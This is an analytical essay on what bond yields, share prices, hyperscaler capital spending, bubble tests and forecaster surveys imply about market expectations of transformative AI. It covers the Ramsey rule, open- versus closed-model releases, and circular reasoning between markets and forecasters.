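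Safer debt can explain how yields respond to modest growth but not to explosive growth. Growth that makes debt safer can lower yields only until the compensation for risk reaches zero, whereas the Ramsey rule sets no limit on how much growth can raise them. If investors became convinced that growth of 30% was coming, the Ramsey effect should be larger and yields should rise.

### Gains that go to people who save

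Yields could also fall if buyers of safe bonds don't expect to share in AI's gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI moves wealth towards owners of risky assets such as shares. Workers who own few shares may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more and buy safe bonds.

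In Caballero's model of the AI boom, the extra saving comes from the rich instead. The outlook is more hopeful because everyone's consumption can rise while yields fall.

Chow and colleagues thought in their 2023 essay that economists should not make too much of unequal gains. Wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so if they expected to become much richer, their wish to spend early would push interest rates up even if nobody else gained. The two sides disagree about whether the winners would borrow against their future gains, and whether they or anxious workers set the price of safe bonds, and neither side has settled this with data.

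Small changes in assumptions can reverse the answer. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. Households therefore compete for wealth in advance, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

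Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning only the company that made them can run or modify them freely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Its sample has 47 releases, 24 closed and 23 open.

Thirty-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero. The rise around open releases was statistically weaker, and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend. The difference between closed and open releases was more robust.

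Neither a model's performance, nor its distance from the best model of the day, nor the country of an open model's developer consistently explained the pattern, even though open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones and many come from China. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more kinds of companies to borrow and invest, which would raise rates, or that investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people than those from closed models. Open and closed releases may also have happened to coincide with different conditions in the bond market.

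This result makes it harder to treat yields as a measure of AI progress. If investors responded only to what AI can do, similar technology should not move yields in opposite directions depending on its licence. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample and still found that yields fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, though the result was less statistically significant. Their larger sample omits several open-model developers that Björkegren included, such as Alibaba and Mistral.

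Together, the studies suggest that low yields don't necessarily mean investors expect slow AI progress. If good news about AI lowers yields, for any of these reasons, yields could be low partly because investors are optimistic. Hyperscalers' capital spending, by contrast, seems to imply expectations of fast growth, as Wachter and Wachter argue.

### Waiting for other investors to come round

If the Ramsey rule is right and an investor correctly believes that transformative AI is near, the obvious bet is to short long-term government bonds, which lose value when yields rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors were forgoing about $1 trillion in gains if long-term rates should have been three percentage points higher. A rise of that size would cut the price of a fund holding long-dated inflation-linked bonds by roughly 60%.

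The bet pays only when yields rise, however, and yields won't rise until other investors change their minds or growth actually speeds up. Say that the short position costs 2% a year to keep open and gains 60% when other investors come round. (The cost is invented.)

| Chance that others come round in a given year | Average yearly profit |
|---|---|
| 3% | −0.2% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 13% |

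Meanwhile, an ordinary one-point move in yields brings a gain or loss of about 20%. Few fund managers would accept swings of that size for an average profit of 1%. This calculation depends on the investor's higher-order belief about when others will be persuaded, not on the date AI arrives. A comment on *AGI and the EMH* likewise argued that shorting bonds is a bet on when the world will realise that AI is near, and that an investor can believe AI is near while expecting the world not to realise it for years.

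This is synchronisation risk over many years instead of months. Another commenter described how it could reinforce itself. If early believers fear that beliefs will stop spreading and leave them "holding the bag", they won't short bonds. Yields then stay low, which gives the next believer even less reason to expect a rise. Bonds could stay mispriced even if many investors privately recognise the mistake.

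The profit may also come too late to be worth much. If others are persuaded only shortly before transformative AI arrives, the investor collects the money just as everyone is about to become very rich or die, and the Ramsey rule implies that money has little value in either case.

Someone replied in the same discussion that a few traders can move a market, and that a believer can still profit if others are slow to agree. Believers can also borrow at today's rates and spend the money now, without waiting for anyone to agree, as Chow and colleagues recommended to philanthropists. But only very many or very rich borrowers could affect a market in which private investors held about $17 trillion of government bonds.

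### Do bond traders think about transformative AI at all?

A more basic objection is that traders may have no view on transformative AI for the price to reflect. One forum commenter wrote that traders' "heads don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". On this view, a price combines only what traders have thought about, so we can't infer the answer to a question from it if hardly any traders have considered that question, or if the ones who have considered it control little money.

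Chow and colleagues' essay had already defended the opposite presumption. When the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bomb used lithium. They also thought it unlikely that skilled investors would ignore an opportunity worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the discussion, they appear to have endorsed a reply from someone who found it hard to believe that traders had overlooked such a widely publicised industry. Another commenter argued that it makes no difference whether traders assign transformative AI a low probability or never think about it, because they lose the same money if they are wrong.

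That last reply explains why traders have an incentive to think about AI, but they also need to be able to act on their conclusions. Buying lithium shares did not require waiting years for a profit, but a bet on interest rates may. A commenter familiar with the trading firm Jane Street said that nobody there makes interest-rate bets that may take years to pay off. An employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

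The commenters also argued about the Covid-19 pandemic. American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some forum members started preparing for an outbreak. One side saw this as proof that investors can ignore public warnings. The other replied that investors had sensibly waited for evidence that the virus was spreading outside China, which arrived at about that time. Both accounts are consistent with prices moving only when a danger is nearly certain. The delay was a few weeks for the pandemic but could be much longer for transformative AI.

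The claim that bond traders never think about AI is less plausible now than in 2023. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, cites Andrews and Farboodi's paper and Lustig's article in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, which argues that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, even if it raises growth later. That is a view about how AI affects bonds, not a probability that AI will transform the economy or end it.

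Research of this kind may also change the market behavior it measures. If traders read that yields fall after impressive model releases, some may buy bonds at the next release because they expect others to buy, whatever they think of the model. Their buying would push yields down, and later studies would find a clearer pattern that contained less information about growth.

Low yields are probably better evidence about the next few years than about the next 30. One commenter thought a fair number of investors might have some estimate for transformative AI within five or even ten years, but almost none had one for 30 years ahead. The reward for being right is also larger when the change is close, since a 50% chance within five years should raise the 30-year rate by 13 points. And an investor who expects explosive growth in three years has to wait at most three years for growth itself to push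 rates up, even if nobody else is persuaded sooner.

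## What share prices and capital spending say about future AI

Bond yields show little sign that investors expect explosive growth, yet the largest technology companies are spending as though AI had become far more productive. Wachter and Wachter derive a forecast from this spending by calculating how productive AI must be to justify what the companies plan to spend through 2027. They assume that companies invest only when they expect to profit, and find that managers must believe productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

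### From spending to productivity

A company should keep buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its loss in value and the return investors require. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar's worth must earn 40 cents a year. If AI becomes twice as productive, the last dollar's worth earns more than that, and the company buys more equipment until the last dollar's worth earns 40 cents again. In the standard formula they use, this happens when the company owns twice as much equipment. The growth in equipment therefore equals the productivity growth that managers expect.

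The five companies that build most AI data centres spent $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. Let m be the factor by which productivity rises. In the first year the companies replace $155 billion of old equipment and buy another 620 × (m − 1) to reach the new level. Over the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock each year, which comes to 465 × m. Their actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so

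155 + 620 × (m − 1) + 465 × m = 2,452, which gives m = 2.7

The 2027 estimate makes up 44% of that total, and no company had given formal guidance for that year when Wachter and Wachter wrote. If 2027 spending only matched their 2026 figure, m would be 2.4.

### From productivity to growth

Even a large jump in AI productivity adds little to the whole economy at first, because the AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom. Increasing that sector's output 2.7-fold adds about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

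| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter set the chance of each jump at 50% to express the greatest possible uncertainty, and they cite public forecasts to show how widely opinions differ. If the chance were 10% a year instead, the moderate scenario would have a probability of 81% and the most extreme one 1%.

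In the model, each year after 2030 has a 4% chance of a further jump. The safe interest rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%, even when the AI sector has grown to fill the whole economy. Under the Ramsey rule, the resulting growth should raise rates much more.

The increase is small because the extra growth comes in rare jumps. Consumption nearly doubles in four years out of 100 and grows as usual in the rest. This adds about 3.7% a year to average growth, which would raise the safe rate by about 3.7 points if it came steadily. When the extra growth comes in jumps, a bond becomes less valuable to its owner only in the rare years when the owner has just become much richer. The rate then rises by about two points if people dislike risk only mildly. More cautious people give little weight to a small chance of riches and keep saving nearly as much as before. At the level of caution assumed in Wachter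 and Wachter's main result, the rate rises by half a point.

The extra return on shares would have to rise by about three percentage points, because shares would pay best when their owners were already rich. Faster growth would also make American government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter think could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in yields. Low bond yields are therefore consistent with high spending if investors expect AI's gains to come in rare and uncertain jumps.

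### When rivals' spending inflates the forecast

At best, the calculation shows what managers believe, and they may be wrong. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give three ways they could be. Managers may all be too optimistic, like the telecoms managers of the late 1990s whose companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. They may have chosen the wrong technical approach, for example if making models larger stops improving them. Or they may fail to coordinate, so that each company's spending makes sense given what the others spend, but the total is too high.

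The third problem undermines the inference even if every manager judges AI correctly. Suppose two cloud companies each own equipment worth 100, and both believe that AI productivity has risen by half. Without a rival, each would expand to 150. But each expects the other to build more and take its customers, so each adds another 50. Each now owns equipment worth 200, and an economist using Wachter and Wachter's method would infer that productivity had doubled, which neither company believes.

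Wachter and Wachter reply that the implied jump is still large when they treat each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The jump ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle. Treating companies separately doesn't solve the problem, because each company in the example has also doubled its own equipment.

The BIS model of the AI race gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. The last two rows of the table divide the companies' spending by the BIS estimates of overinvestment before applying Wachter and Wachter's formula. The second and third rows are Wachter and Wachter's own variations.

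| Change to the calculation | Implied productivity, as a multiple of its earlier level |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2 |
| Companies do most of their expanding near 2027 | 3.4 to 5.0 |
| Spending is 1.5 times the efficient level | 1.9 |
| Spending is three times the efficient level | 1.2 |

If productivity had risen only 1.2 times, AI would add less than 1% to GDP in the moderate scenario. These corrections are approximate because the two models measure investment differently. Wachter and Wachter go too far in their slides when they call their estimate an upper bound on the true gain. The timing of the spending could push the figure up, and they accept in their paper that managers can also be too cautious.

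The estimate could also be too high because the companies may build for demand they think is unlikely, for fear of spending too little.

### How little a share price adds

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of jumps in productivity after 2030. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 paid yearly dividends of about 1% of their share price. They assume that investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, made up of a 2.7% yield on long-term inflation-linked bonds and a 5% premium for risk. With dividends at 1%, investors must expect them to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump in productivity would produce that growth on average.

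Most of the 7% comes from the assumed risk premium, not from share prices. With a premium of 3%, the implied growth would be two points lower. Halving every share price would lower it by only one point, because dividends would rise to about 2% of the price. The method also treats expected growth across 500 companies as the growth rate of the AI sector alone.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

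Share prices are even harder to read as forecasts if people buy AI shares as insurance against AI. *Hedging the Singularity*, by Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, models a sudden leap in AI that raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves ordinary households' share of it. Households then consume 25% less, and an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them as before. AI companies' dividends grow 3.2-fold in the leap, compared with 1.2-fold for other companies, so AI shares provide extra income when households need it most.

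| Yearly chance of a leap | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The insurance is incomplete because households can't buy the whole AI industry. Founders and early investors hold much of it, and some of the companies that would gain don't exist yet. If households could buy stakes in the whole industry, including those future companies, they could protect themselves fully, and most of the extra price would disappear. The risk of extinction also lowers the price, because no investor would survive to receive the gains. If one leap in five killed everyone, AI shares in the bottom row would cost 1.7 times as much as other shares instead of twice as much.

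An analyst who overlooked the insurance motive would infer too much growth from these prices. In the bottom row, the analyst would read the price gap as nearly four percentage points of extra dividend growth a year for AI companies, but households in the model initially expect only about two.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, shareholders become richer in an AI boom. AI shares therefore add to their risk, and they pay less for them than expected profits alone would justify. An analyst who ignored this would underestimate the profits shareholders expect. To infer a forecast from a share price, an analyst needs to know whether shareholders expect AI to make them richer or poorer.

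The evidence for the insurance motive is weak. The paper compares its results only loosely with market prices, and AI agents wrote nearly all of it from Chen's outline. A better test would check whether workers whose jobs AI threatens hold more AI shares than similar workers in safer jobs. Even if they do, that would be evidence about first-order beliefs, because people can buy insurance without guessing what other investors think.

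### Statistical tests for exuberance

Some researchers look for bubbles in the pattern of prices alone. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested 12 large technology and chip companies by estimating how each day's share price depends on the previous day's:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + effect of recent changes + error

If δ equals 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If δ is above 1, a higher price leads to a larger expected rise the next day. Sarkar and Wells re-estimated δ every day using all the data up to that point. They dated the start of an exuberant episode to when the evidence that δ was above 1 passed a threshold and stayed above it for about two months. They used a separate threshold to date the end.

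The new test mainly improves on an older one by allowing for changes in volatility. The older test assumes that the typical size of price swings stays the same, so it can wrongly flag a turbulent period as exuberance. It flagged 11 of the 12 companies between 2022 and 2026, while the new test flagged six.

| Company or index | Exuberant episode |
|---|---|
| TSMC | From September 2025, still under way when the data ended |
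| Alphabet | From October 2025, still under way |
| Micron (memory chips) | From October 2025, still under way |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Broadcom, Palantir, ASML, Meta | Short or weak episodes |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | No sustained episode |
| Nasdaq index | None between 2020 and 2026 |

(For Nvidia, two of the paper's charts give January to August 2024 instead.)

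A share with no exuberance has about a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold, so one false alarm among 12 companies would be unsurprising. Six crossings are harder to attribute to chance, but these shares tend to move together, so false alarms may come in groups. When Sarkar and Wells estimated δ over the whole period from 2022 to 2026, Micron was the only company whose margin of error lay entirely above 1.

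A larger problem is that prices can grow explosively because fundamentals do, as Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. Suppose a company's profits double every year and its shares always trade at 20 times profits. The share price then also doubles every year, and the test signals exuberance even though the shares never become more expensive relative to profits.

Nvidia may be such a case. Sarkar and Wells found that its supposed bubble began after a surprisingly good earnings report, and they treat this timing as support for their method. But the share price would also have started to climb then if investors were responding correctly to good earnings. Nvidia's revenue kept growing after the supposed bubble ended, and its shares later reached higher prices.

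Wang and Chen suggest testing the gap between the price and an estimate of fundamental value. This would deal with the example of doubling profits, but the estimate could be wrong. If it leaves out growth that investors rightly expect, fairly priced shares will look too expensive. Any such test therefore also tests the analyst's valuation model.

A test result showing no exuberance does not rule out a large fall either. The same test dates the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq from April 1995 to September 2000 and detects nothing comparable after 2020, yet the index lost 18% in the autumn of 2026. The data ended months before the October record, though, so the test might have produced a different result by then.

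### What forecasters say when asked directly

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by asking people what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a middle date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

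Wachter and Wachter instead cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for general AI in March 2026 was about 2028. The definitions differ, but someone who expects general AI in 2050 has much less reason to think a further jump in 2029 is as likely as not.

The survey question also involves higher-order beliefs, because general AI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has. Panellists therefore had to predict each other's opinions. This matters most if future systems meet only part of the definition.

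Direct forecasts can be wrong too. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a limit of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports growth forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median in each group was 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from assumptions about how much cognitive work AI can automate. The table compares these figures with those Wachter and Wachter derive.

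| Forecast | Extra GDP growth a year, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Automation model, modest scenario | less than 0.5 by 2030 |
| Survey median | 0.5 |
| Survey, if AI progress is very rapid | 1.8 by 2050 |
| Spending model, moderate scenario | 0.8 |
| Spending model, transformative scenario | 2.8 |
| Spending model, "singularity" scenario | 8.3 |

(For rapid progress, the table subtracts a long-run baseline of 1.7% from the forecast of 3.5%. The spending model's figures are averages for 2024 to 2030.)

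The moderate scenario is close to the survey median, and it is the only one that the spending data support on their own. The forecasts implied by companies' spending therefore differ from direct forecasts much less than the 58% figure suggests. The larger gap comes from assuming that more jumps may follow.

The survey also shows that growth forecasts are a poor guide to what people expect AI to be able to do. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that disagreement about AI capabilities explained only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts. Respondents who imagined the same AI progress still expected very different effects on the economy. Investors could similarly agree about capabilities and disagree about share prices, or the reverse.

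### When markets and forecasters cite each other

Agreement between markets and forecasters is weaker evidence if each has relied on the other. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attributed high valuations and the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates trends in investment as well as capability. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, in turn, uses the growth survey to discuss how much AI should change the way people invest.

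Wachter and Wachter's scenarios contain a similar loop. They compare their results with forecasts from Metaculus and predictions by Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Musk and Amodei both run companies that buy enormous amounts of computing power, so their predictions and the industry's spending partly reflect the same optimism.

Such a loop can create confidence without new evidence. Suppose everyone starts with even odds that AI will be highly profitable, and a large spending plan justifies doubling the odds. A forecaster who sees the plan raises the probability from 50% to 67%. An investor sees both the plan and the forecast, treats them as independent, and doubles the odds twice, to 80%. A company then sees the plan, the forecast and the higher share price, and doubles the odds three times, to 89%, even though the plan is the only evidence any of them has.

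The investor and the company both misjudge what other people's opinions are based on, which is a mistake about higher-order beliefs. They could avoid it by asking what the forecast would have been without any market data. A forecast based on tests of AI systems provides evidence beyond the spending figures, while one that extrapolates from investment largely repeats them. The forecasters' written explanations show that they think about markets, but not how much this changes their numbers.

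### When a market forecast deserves trust

A market forecast is most reliable when traders are paid soon and the payment depends directly on the event being forecast. For example, a contract might pay 100 in three months if an AI system has passed a named test by then, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% can buy it at 40 and expect to gain 20 on average. They can ignore what other traders think, because they can hold the contract until it settles. If enough well-informed people with money agree, their buying pushes the price towards 60.

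Shares in an AI company have no set date on which they pay out for a correct forecast of AI. Even if an investor is right about the technology, their return also depends on competition, interest rates and what later buyers believe.

A contract loses its advantages as the payment date moves further away. At an interest rate of 5%, a certain payment of 100 in 2050 is worth about 31 today, so a price of 31 could mean that traders are nearly sure of the event. Few traders would wait 24 years for the money, and most would plan to resell, so their beliefs about other traders would matter again. No contract can reward someone for correctly predicting human extinction. The wording matters too, since a contract that pays when most experts agree that general AI exists is a bet on the experts' opinions.

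A company that builds a data centre risks its own money and can earn it back from customers without reselling the building, so its capital spending is better evidence about future AI than its executives' speeches. But most of the money goes on equipment that lasts only about four to six years, so the spending is mainly evidence about the demand that companies expect, or fear losing to rivals, over those years. It is only weak evidence about AI in 2040.
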